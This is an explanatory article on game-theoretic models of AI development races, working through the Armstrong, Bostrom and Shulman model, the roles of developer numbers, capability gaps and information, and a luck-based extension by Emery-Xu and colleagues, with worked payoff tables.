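# Game-theoretic models of AI development races: number of developers, capability gaps and information

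## What race models are meant to explain

An AI race model is a simple mathematical game in which several developers compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The developers may be companies or states, and the prize may be market share or the lead that would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first such model in 2013, and economists, philosophers and political scientists have written others since.

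Race models are meant to explain why developers might all cut safety work even if every one of them fears a disaster that would hurt the losers of the race as much as the winner. They also examine whether it matters how many developers there are, how close they are in ability, and what they know about one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take up these questions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because the heads of several American AI firms spoke in favour of slower development in September 2026, yet each firm may still reason that if it slowed down, a rival would press ahead.

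Solving a model on paper proves what follows from its assumptions, and computer simulations do much the same for populations too large or too varied for that. Neither method can show that the assumptions hold. Experiments show how people and language models choose in a game someone else designed. Records of real races show what developers did, but many causes were at work at once.

### A race in one table

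The *players* in a game are those whose choices affect the result. In a race model, they are the developers. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, including fear.

Take two equally able developers, A and B, and two strategies, careful and hasty. The first to finish gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance; a hasty developer beats a careful one four times in five. A careful winner's system is safe. A hasty winner's system causes a disaster one time in ten, and then nobody collects the prize and both developers lose 100. (All of these numbers are inventions.)

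A hasty win is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average. If A is hasty and B is careful, A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 80 = 64. B has a 20% chance of winning 100 and an 8% chance of losing 100 in the disaster, so its expected payoff is 20 − 8 = 12. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs in the table, which lists A's payoff first.

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 50, 50 | 12, 64 |
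| A hasty | 64, 12 | 35, 35 |

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. A's best response is to hurry whether B is careful (64 against 50) or hasty (35 against 12), and the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both to hurry. Each then expects 35 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of disaster is 10% instead of zero. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

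The developers are not reckless here, since their payoffs already include how bad the disaster would be for them. But when A switches from care to haste while B stays careful, A gains 14 and B loses 38, with 30 of that loss coming from a lower chance of winning the prize and 8 from expected harm from the disaster. A has no reason to consider either loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the same two elements, a contest for the prize and harm to others, from developers' discounting of the future, which the table leaves out.

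If the chance that a hasty system causes a disaster rises from 10% to 30%, the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two Nash equilibria. In one, both developers are careful and each expects 50. Neither gains by switching, because a developer that turned hasty alone would expect only 32. In the other, both are hasty and each expects 5, but a developer that turned careful alone would expect −4. With these payoffs, the dilemma lasts until the chance of disaster reaches about 19%. Both equilibria exist from there to about 43%, and above that care is the best response whatever the rival does.

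Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a similar switch in general form, for two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Write W for the payoff of the country that gets AGI first, L for the payoff of the other, c for the cost of risky AGI to each of them, and x for the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerated one (x is below one half). Accelerating against a baseline rival then pays if

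(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

The left side is the extra expected prize from going faster and the right side is the cost. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds and a coordination game if it fails. Greater danger never moves them out of the coordination game, because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the whole of c as soon as either one accelerates, even if the baseline country wins. One country's restraint alone therefore adds no safety. This assumption is pessimistic. The invented game has a 43% threshold only because a careful winner is safe in that game.

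The number of developers, the capability gap and information affect the game in different ways. Adding a third developer to the 10% game increases the temptation to be hasty. If a hasty developer is still four times as likely to win as each careful one, its payoff against two careful rivals is 53, compared with 33 when all three are careful. The gain from haste is therefore 20, up from 14 with two developers. A large lead can remove the temptation. Suppose there are only two developers, and A is so far ahead that it wins 95 times in 100 with care and 99 times with haste. Against a careful B, haste would cut A's payoff from 95 to 79. Information matters most in the 30% game, where A's best choice depends on what it believes about B. Care is better for A as long as it puts the chance that B is hasty below two in three. Other invented numbers would give other answers, and the same caution applies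 to the published models.

### Does safety work cost speed?

The table holds only if skipping precautions helps a developer win the race, and nearly every race model assumes that it does. In the 2013 model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), precautions slow a developer down. In the simulated race of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores precautions moves faster by a fixed factor. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models as players, companies advance 1 step in a safe round and 1.5 steps in an unsafe one.

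*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the reasoning behind the assumption that safety trades off against speed. Testing, careful data collection and research into a system's social effects use resources that a company could have put into building a less constrained system sooner. The assumption holds even if safety work speeds a project up a little, as long as the same money and people would have sped it up more elsewhere.

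Competition does not always reduce safety. Some safety work makes a product easier to sell, because the system does what its user asked more reliably. Askell and colleagues add that unsafe products can damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and regulation. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar penalty in its game, as a chance that the market discovers a team is unsafe and stops using its products. Abraham and colleagues mention that hurried development could also cause minor accidents, leading to a public backlash that stalls the whole effort. Being first may also bring little advantage. Companies that enter a market late can draw on the front-runner's research and know more about customers and rules, and Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may outweigh those of the first mover. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. *How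 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause catastrophe, also denies that competition always reduces safety and argues that its effects must be shown case by case.

These exceptions apply more to everyday faults than to catastrophes. Customers notice when a product is unreliable, but they cannot evaluate the safety of aviation software, as Askell and colleagues point out, and they will find a complex machine-learning model no easier. Unsafe products can also harm people who didn't buy them, such as pedestrians hit by a car with faulty brakes. Few buyers would pay much extra for a small reduction in a risk that the whole world shares. The trade-off between safety and speed is therefore doubtful for ordinary reliability, but much more plausible for expensive precautions against rare disasters, such as delaying a finished system's release for months of tests.

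### Patent races and arms races

Race models take most of their methods from the economics of patents. Loury (1979) modelled identical firms that each pay a sum at the start to pursue the same invention. Paying more raises a firm's rate of discovery, and its chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. With more firms in the race, each invests less, but the invention arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980) added a running cost that each firm pays until one of them wins. A rival's success then ends a firm's spending as well as its chance of winning, and each firm invests more, not less, when rivals join.

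Predictions about how the gap between competitors affects their effort are just as sensitive to a model's assumptions. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes races in which firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others drop out once one is far enough ahead. However, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this literature, reports simulations by Doraszelski in which the leader eases off and relies on what it has already learned, while the laggard works harder to catch up. Gilbert concludes that the predictions depend on exactly how research turns into discovery.

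The other source of these models is the theory of arms races. Abraham and colleagues trace their game to Schelling's 1960 work on strategy between rivals and Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself threatens its neighbours and gives them a reason to arm too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify two dangers of an AI race that are familiar from this tradition, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. The third, which they call new, is that people could lose control of the AI itself, whichever country built it.

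Models of AI races add the third danger, a common disaster, to the older race models. The loser of a patent race has wasted its research budget, but it is not affected by how careful the winner was. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from patent races by the common disaster, which permanently ends both firms' profits. Some later games leave it out. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, an unsafe company risks only its own earnings. The possibility of a common disaster also limits how far results from the patent literature apply to AI races, because those results are about how much firms spend on research, and spending more does not by itself make a firm less careful.

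### Four things called information sharing

People who recommend that AI developers share information can mean at least four different things.

In the 2013 model and its closest successors, "information" means what developers know about their own and each other's capability. Developers know nobody's capability under no information, only their own under private information, and everyone's under public information. When a developer reveals its capability, its rivals learn the size of the gap between them, but the gap doesn't change.

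Laggards can use published capability findings to catch up, which shrinks the lead that allowed the front-runner to take its time.

Developers may also share safety methods, but in the invented game, a method that makes hasty systems safer can increase the risk. When haste carries a 30% chance of disaster, two careful developers stay careful and run no risk. If a shared method cuts that chance to 10%, the prisoner's dilemma returns, so both developers hurry and run a 10% risk. A method that makes precautions quicker favours care instead. If, in the 10% game, a careful developer could beat a hasty one two times in five instead of one in five, haste against a careful rival would yield 48. Mutual care yields 50, so it would be stable.

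Finally, a developer may let its rivals observe whether it is currently taking its precautions and how fast it is going. Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize this. In all their games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will, and a threat to punish a broken agreement cannot work if nobody can detect the breach. A one-shot game cannot include such observation, since all players move only once and at the same time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes this point about the 2013 model. Decades earlier, in the patent-race literature, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a delay in seeing a rival's research lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond.

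In games played over time, observing a rival's capability can also reveal its conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, so a rival who observes that capability at every moment can tell whether the firm has been racing. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival can react, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

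## The 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let developers choose any level of precautions from none to full, instead of only care or haste as in the invented game, and assigned their capabilities at random. They solved the game three times, changing only what developers know about capability. Their equations show that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capability, but once developers know their own, learning their rivals' can make the race safer or more dangerous. They wrote in the abstract that more knowledge means more danger, which is a stronger claim than their equations support.

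Two years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had announced a model in which the risk of catastrophe depended on the number of competitors, the rate at which they could trade risk for speed, how strongly each preferred to be the first to build safe AI, and random noise in development times. The first three correspond roughly to n, µ and e in the 2013 model, which omits the noise. Much of the later criticism concerns this omission.

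### The rules

The model has n developers. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A developer gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. It does not mind who wins if e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, which would describe developers who prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The disaster need not end humanity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every developer with nothing.

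Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, so µ determines how much ability matters relative to skipping precautions. If µ is 0.5, a developer with no ability that takes no precautions outscores one with maximum ability that takes all of them. If µ is 6, dropping every precaution makes up for only a sixth of the gap between minimum and maximum ability.

All developers choose their safety levels at the same time and keep to them, and Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium.

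### How careful each developer is

A small cut in precautions, ε, makes the developer more likely to win. If the rival it overtakes has the same safety level s, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The cut also makes the developer's system more dangerous, which matters only if that developer wins.

**No information.** Developers that know nobody's capability, including their own, are all in the same position and choose the same s. If one of them cuts its precautions by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. (Extra rivals make it likelier that someone is just ahead, but less likely that this someone is the best of them all. With capabilities spread evenly, the two effects cancel.) The gain is therefore εes/µ. The cost is ε/n, since the developer would have won one time in n anyway and now wins with a more dangerous system. The two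 balance when

s = µ/(en),

and developers take full precautions if µ is at least en. Extra rivals reduce safety here by making a cut cheaper, because a developer that will probably lose seldom has to live with the risk it added.

**Private information.** A developer that knows only its own capability, x, can choose its precautions based on x. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule s(x) that every developer follows. They assume that a more capable developer always gets a higher score because, they argue, developers would destroy some of their capability if having more lowered their chance of winning. A developer then wins if all its n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

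The cost of a cut is ε times this probability, so it is tiny for a weak developer and substantial for a strong one. The gain is again es for each rival overtaken, but a cut goes further than before, because more capable rivals are also more careful and the scores bunch together. With two developers and e = 1, for instance, the rule turns out to be s = x/2. A rival with 0.2 more capability is then only 0.1 ahead in score, so a cut of 0.1 is enough to catch it. Setting gain equal to cost gives

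es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x,

where s′ is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. The solution is

s = x/k, with k = en − e + 1.

A developer takes full precautions if its capability is at least k, and each extra rival raises k by e.

**Public information.** When everyone's capability is known, the leader's precautions depend on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses s. To overtake it, the next developer, the runner-up, must choose a safety level below s − Δ, and would then win a prize worth less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader's safety level is

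s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the lead is larger than e. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 1, it takes 0.3 of full precautions. If e = 0.5, the runner-up minds losing less, and the leader can afford 0.6. For e below 1 the game has other equilibria in which the leader is less careful, but in those the runner-up chooses so low a safety level that it would rather lose than win.

Before capabilities are drawn, the risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s for the winner. Under private information, this average is taken over the capability of the most capable developer, which has a mean of nµ/(n + 1). Under public information, it is taken over that developer's lead over the next most capable, which has a mean of µ/(n + 1). The second formula in each row of the table applies when some or all developers reach full precautions.

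| Information | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

### Some numbers

These formulas give the following disaster risks.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | Developers (n) | None | Private | Public |
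|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

In the first row, µ = 3 exceeds en = 2, so with no information both developers take full precautions. Under private information, k is 2, and the winner takes less than full precautions only if both developers have a capability below 2. That happens in four out of nine races, and the average risk in those races is one in three, so the overall risk is about 15%.

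Under public information, the average lead is 1, which is just enough for the leader to take full precautions. The risk is still 30%, because a lead above 1 makes the leader no safer, while a lead below 1 makes it less safe. The lead is below 1 in five out of nine races, and the average risk in those races is 53%.

In all three cases, the most capable developer wins, as it would if everyone took full precautions, so cutting safety adds risk without changing anyone's place. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a formula for how much the developers themselves lose as a result. In the first row under public information, each can expect a payoff of 0.35 before capabilities are known, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But neither can take full precautions alone, because the other would then cut its own and overtake it.

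With five developers and µ fixed at 3, halving enmity lowers the risk from 40% to zero under no information and from 54% to 33% under public information. A larger µ also reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, so people can do little about it except favour lines of research in which recklessness gives little advantage. They see more scope for reducing enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

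### More developers usually means a smaller lead

Under public information, the number of developers affects the risk only by changing the lead. The average lead shrinks as developers are added, because each one might have a capability close to the top. With e = 1 and µ = 3, it falls from 1 with two developers to 0.75 with three, 0.5 with five and 0.27 with ten, while the risk rises from 30% to 40%, 54% and 73%.

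If capabilities are known, a newcomer far behind the runner-up changes nothing, because the leader wasn't worried about developers that far back. The model therefore gives no reason to count developers when people can measure the lead directly.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of developers. In the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* (2017), a reader inferred that people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most researchers, and expected a merged group to be more capable and so lose less by being careful. This reasoning holds if the leader is one of the groups that merge. In the model's equations, however, a merger only removes one developer from the random draw and doesn't increase anyone's capability.

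The risk can rise if trailing developers pool their capabilities. For example, with e = 1, suppose three developers have capabilities of 3, 2 and 1.8. The leader is 1 ahead and takes full precautions. If the other two merge and reach 2.7, the lead falls to 0.3 and the disaster risk rises from zero to 70%, even though there is one fewer developer.

More developers mean more danger, except under private information. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is then 2.1% with two developers and 0.5% with five. Only developers with a capability below k take risks, and one of them can win only if all the others are below k too. With two developers, k is 1.5, and both fall below it in one in 16 races. With five, k is 3, so each developer needs twice the capability before it takes full precautions. But all five fall below 3 in only one in 32 races, and the average risk in those races is also lower, at one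 in six instead of one in three.

The exception occurs only when developers' capabilities vary widely. At e = 0.5, five developers are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, and at e = 1 only if it is above about 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues add that splitting a group in two to exploit this effect would require the halves to forget each other's capabilities.

### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

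In the model, it can be dangerous for developers to learn their own capability. A developer that learns it is very weak knows it will almost never win, so it has almost nothing to lose by dropping its precautions. A slightly stronger developer must then expect reckless rivals just behind it, so it cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. The same reasoning applies at every higher level of capability. With two developers, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, both would take full precautions if they knew nothing about capabilities. Once each knows its own, even the most capable possible developer takes only two thirds of full precautions, and the risk rises from zero to 56%.

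If the developers also learn each other's capabilities, the risk falls to 42%. A weak developer that sees it can't catch up with the leader stops trying, because it values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. The formulas show that public information is safer than private information whenever µ ≤ e < 1, for any number of developers. With two developers and e = 0.5, it stays safer until µ reaches about 1.7.

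Above that, public information is more dangerous than private information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information, a dangerous winner requires every developer to be weak, and the probability of this shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ as the range widens. Under public information, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two developers be close, which has a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. In the rows with µ = 6, public information is therefore about four times as dangerous as private information with two developers, and about 36 times as dangerous with five.

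The difference between public and private information is clearest when enmity (e) is very low. As e approaches zero, the risk disappears under public information, but under private information, with two developers and µ = 1, it falls only to 33%. A developer that barely minds losing still has a reason to race, because if it took full precautions, it would fall behind a rival that may be less able and therefore less careful. (At exactly e = 0, full precautions by everyone would also be stable.) Very low enmity therefore reliably removes the risk only if developers also know each other's capabilities, which qualifies the line that ends Armstrong and colleagues' discussion of enmity, "Friendly teams make friendly AIs".

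The paper's advice on secrecy is more cautious than its abstract. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share information about capability when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), still states in general terms that knowledge increases danger, but adds that the lessons hold only if the results persist in more realistic models.

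Readers have mostly repeated the result in its general form. One commenter on *A model of AI development*, a discussion of the 2013 report, welcomed it as an answer to people who complain that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is too secretive. The EA Forum's *AI race* page presents the model as an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. It adds a second hazard, that people who learn of the result may adopt a culture of secrecy, making it harder for rivals to build trust.

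The safest of the three cases is also the hardest to bring about, because it requires developers not to know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were close to this position, because research groups knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. Once developers have a fair idea of their own capability, only the private and public information cases remain, and the model does not show that either is safer in general.

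### The assumptions behind the results

A commenter in the 2013 discussion complained that the model ignores damage to a developer's reputation, and suggested that modellers can get any result they like by choosing what to include. Others replied that powerful organizations can hide their accidents, and mentioned the Soviet attempt to cover up Chernobyl. If the damage to reputation were large, cutting precautions would harm a developer more than the model assumes, and every safety level in the formulas would be too low. Like other commercial penalties, though, reputational damage applies more to everyday faults than to catastrophes.

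The zero risk in some cases is exact, although the paper's derivation omits higher-order terms and another commenter suspected that the zero came from a first-order approximation. If µ is at least en, no developer gains by reducing precautions by any amount when all the others take full precautions. The risk is then zero because the model assumes that full precautions remove all danger. If some danger remained however careful the developers were, every figure in the table would understate the risk.

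In the 2017 thread, a reader asked whether anything in the model was specific to AI, since it would describe bioengineering or a superweapon just as well. Armstrong and colleagues had already said that it applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. Another participant answered that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad, which amounts to choosing a lower e for nuclear weapons. Only the choice of numbers ties the model to AI, and the paper does not estimate any of them.

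In the model, each developer chooses its level of precaution once, at the start. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which developers gradually reduce their precautions in response to one another, but their equations contain only the final result. Real developers can change course. A reader in the 2017 thread pointed out that a laboratory may become much more careful once its leaders believe that its current work poses an existential risk, and thought this a reason to doubt that developers become more dangerous by learning their own capability. A real developer that discovers its capability is high might learn that the danger is close, as well as that it is likely to win, which is all it learns in the model.

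Revision can also favor speed. Another reader noted that companies profit from having the best system at every stage of the race, so they have reasons to hurry throughout. The two objections have opposite implications, and a game with a single move cannot show which matters more.

The model assumes that all developers have the same enmity, meaning that they mind a rival's success to the same degree. If enmities differ, the leader's precautions under public information depend on the enmity of the developers behind it, not on its own, and the developer that limits those precautions need not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a third developer is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1. The runner-up would try to overtake only if the leader's safety level exceeded 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but the third developer would try once it exceeded 0.6/1 = 0.6. Better relations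 between the first two would then leave the risk unchanged. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes that firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, which in the model would reduce every developer's enmity at once.

The model assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues justify this by saying that a developer that causes a disaster first has, in effect, won the race. This covers accidents before the race ends, but not those afterwards, when a loser may complete its own system. In the public-information case, the runner-up's safety level is lower than the leader's by the full size of the lead, and with e = 1 it is zero. If a system with zero safety were switched on, a disaster would be certain by the model's definition. The results therefore rest on the assumption that the winner can stop everyone else, or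 that the losers start again with better precautions.

Developers would behave differently if they knew that a loser's system could also do harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models the overall risk as depending on a weighted sum of the winner's and the losers' precautions. For plausible weights, the risk in this model rises as the losers' precautions are given more weight, because losers tend to be weak developers that have cut their precautions the most, and because each developer is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

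The developer with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Two developers that know they are equally capable therefore end up taking no precautions, even if e is only 0.1. As long as they are tied at some level of safety above zero, either can turn an even chance into a certain win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other, so both keep cutting until none are left. Sellers of identical goods undercut each other's prices in the same way.

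*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a LessWrong post from 2018, calls this feature of such games a cliff, because a vanishingly small increase in risk produces a large increase in the chance of winning and is therefore always worth taking. The post also questions whether anyone can adjust safety so finely, since a laboratory cannot move a billionth of a researcher's effort from one task to another. If safety in the example could change only in steps of 0.1, with e unchanged at 0.1, two equal developers that both start with full precautions would keep them, and the risk would be zero instead of 100%. A step down would reduce a developer's expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.9.

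The post derives a general rule for cases where the chance of winning changes smoothly. A developer should move effort from safety to speed only if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of its expected payoff that it would lose if its rival won. The rule holds in the no-information case. A small cut ε lowers safety by a proportion of ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a proportion of nε/µ, so the ratio is µ/(ns). With equally careful rivals, the share lost to a rival's victory is e, so cutting safety is worthwhile until s falls to µ/(en), as Armstrong and colleagues found.

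The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, commented under the post that the cliff explained the information result better than the paper had. Not knowing a rival's capability smooths the cliff, because a developer can no longer be sure that a small cut in safety will win the race. He concluded that developers learning a little more about each other is probably not a problem, since real races are uncertain and a company that comes second can still earn a lot.

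The cliff in the chance of winning explains well why a close race is dangerous under public information. It cannot explain all of the danger, because under private information the chance of winning changes smoothly, yet that case is the most dangerous of the three in the example with e = 0.5 and µ = 1. Later models replaced the certain win with a probability. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the smallest lead guarantees a win only in the limit as uncertainty goes to zero. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) rebuilt the 2013 game so that luck could decide the winner.

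## Adding luck: when knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the developer with the higher score always wins, so two rivals that know they are equally able take no precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) let the weaker developer win by luck. They concluded that public information is then safer than private information, unless even a small lead is very likely to win. Their analysis of rivals that know the gap between them is sound, but their formula for developers that know only their own capability contains an error. When the error is corrected, adding luck no longer makes public information safer than private information in the case they plotted.

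### A race the weaker developer can win

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs and the three information cases of the 2013 model, but allow only two developers, which they call states. Each developer's score is still its capability minus its safety level. If the scores are a and b, the first developer wins with probability

P = exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb)),

where exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z. Economists call this a logistic contest function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A developer whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the 2013 model returns.

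A developer that takes no precautions scores 1 higher than an equally able rival that takes full precautions, so it wins 73% of the time at m = 1, 95% at m = 3 and 99.8% at m = 6. At m = 6, then, luck almost never decides a race between these two developers.

In the 2022 draft of this work, Emery and colleagues expect m to be low if researchers face many possible routes to advanced AI and don't know which will succeed, and high if developers can reach it by running known algorithms on more computing power. They do not estimate m for any real race. The journal article infers only that m rose during the Manhattan Project, as scientists became more certain that a bomb would work.

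### Rivals that know the gap

Suppose that two developers know they are equally able and both choose safety level s. If one cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. At m = 6, a cut of 0.01 raises the chance from 50% to 51.5%, whereas in the 2013 model any cut at all would raise it to 100%. (The article labels m/4 as the effect of a change in m, but it is the effect of a change in score. At a tie, changing m leaves both chances at one half.)

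As before, winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain from the cut is mεes/4. The cost is ε/2, as it was for two developers with no information. The two balance when

s = 2/(em),

and both developers take full precautions if em is 2 or less. With e = 0.1, they take full precautions until m reaches 20, while in the 2013 model the same two developers would take none. Only the product of enmity and decisiveness matters at a tie, so halving either one has the same effect. Enmity is therefore most harmful in decisive races, which is also what Emery-Xu and colleagues find in their simulations of unequal rivals.

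When capabilities differ, the equations have no simple solution, but a computer can solve them. With e = 0.9, they give these results:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety, m = 6 | Laggard's safety, m = 6 | Disaster risk, m = 3 | Disaster risk, m = 6 | Disaster risk, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 17% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

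The table shows the two opposing effects of disclosure that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Developers that learn each other's capability may discover that they are far apart, which makes the race safer, or close, which leads both to cut their precautions. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how common close races are and how much more dangerous they are than races with a wide gap. Luck narrows that difference in danger. Without luck, moving from a gap of 1 to a tie raises the risk from zero to 100%, but at m = 3 it raises the risk only from 9% to 26%.

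In Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations, only the leader competes less when developers learn that their capabilities are far apart, although the paper describes both leader and laggard as doing so. At m = 6, the laggard takes fewer precautions at a gap of 1 than at a tie, but the race is still safer because the laggard seldom wins. They give the example of countries that forgo nuclear weapons because they know they are too far behind, but these countries have left the race, which no developer in the model can do.

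Luck also makes distant races slightly more dangerous, since a careless laggard sometimes wins. This explains an exception to the article's general finding that risk rises with decisiveness, m. In the article's simulations with public information, risk rises steeply with m, then falls a little above about 20 because lucky wins by laggards become rare.

In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager offer some informal evidence for including luck in the model. They write that leading AI laboratories regularly publish results about their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety research, contrary to the 2013 model. This evidence is weak. The 2013 model predicts no precautions only when the leaders are tied. It predicts a good deal of caution when the leader is well ahead or enmity is low. A laboratory can also spend heavily on safety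 research and still skip the precautions that would delay a release.

### Which kind of information is safest

If m is 1 or less, every developer takes full precautions regardless of what it knows, because reducing them would raise its chance of winning too little to be worthwhile. The three information cases differ only in more decisive races, where m is greater than 1.

When nobody knows any capability, both developers choose

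s = µ/(2eD), or 1 if this is larger,

where D is the difference between two chances of beating a randomly drawn rival that takes equal precautions: the chance for the most capable possible developer and the chance for the least capable. Without luck, D is 1 and the formula is the same as in the 2013 model. With luck, D is smaller and the developers are more careful. For e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main figure, the risk is zero until m reaches about 4.8. It is 5% at m = 6 and approaches 20% as luck disappears.

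The article states that a race with no information is never riskier than one with private information, but it makes no such general claim about public information. The 2022 draft does make that claim, but supports it with simulations at extreme values of enmity and capability range rather than a proof.

The figure shows the most discussed result, that private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below about 6 and less dangerous above that. In the draft, the risk at m = 4 is 36% under private information and 31% under public information. At m = 7, it is 45% and 47%, respectively. (The draft prints e = 0.2 beside these numbers, but they fit e = 0.9.) Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that under public information, developers respond quickly as luck becomes more important, because a small cut in precautions no longer decides a close race. Under private information, developers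 respond more slowly because they never learn whether the race is close.

The private-information formula is inconsistent with the other two when the capability range µ shrinks to zero. Both developers then have the same capability and know it, so the three information cases become the same game and must give the same safety level. With e = 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give 2/m, but the formula for private information gives about 1.39/m.

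The proof's mistake is to add luck to a rival's capability before working out how careful that rival will be, so a lucky rival behaves like a more capable one and takes more precautions. In the game Emery-Xu and colleagues define, developers choose their precautions without knowing how lucky they will be. Lucky rivals are therefore no more careful than unlucky ones, which leaves rivals' scores more spread out. A developer that cuts its precautions slightly overtakes fewer rivals, so it has less incentive to cut than the formula implies.

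Solving the game numerically without this mistake gives a risk of about 23% under private information at m = 4, compared with 31% under public information. Private information is also safer at m = 7.

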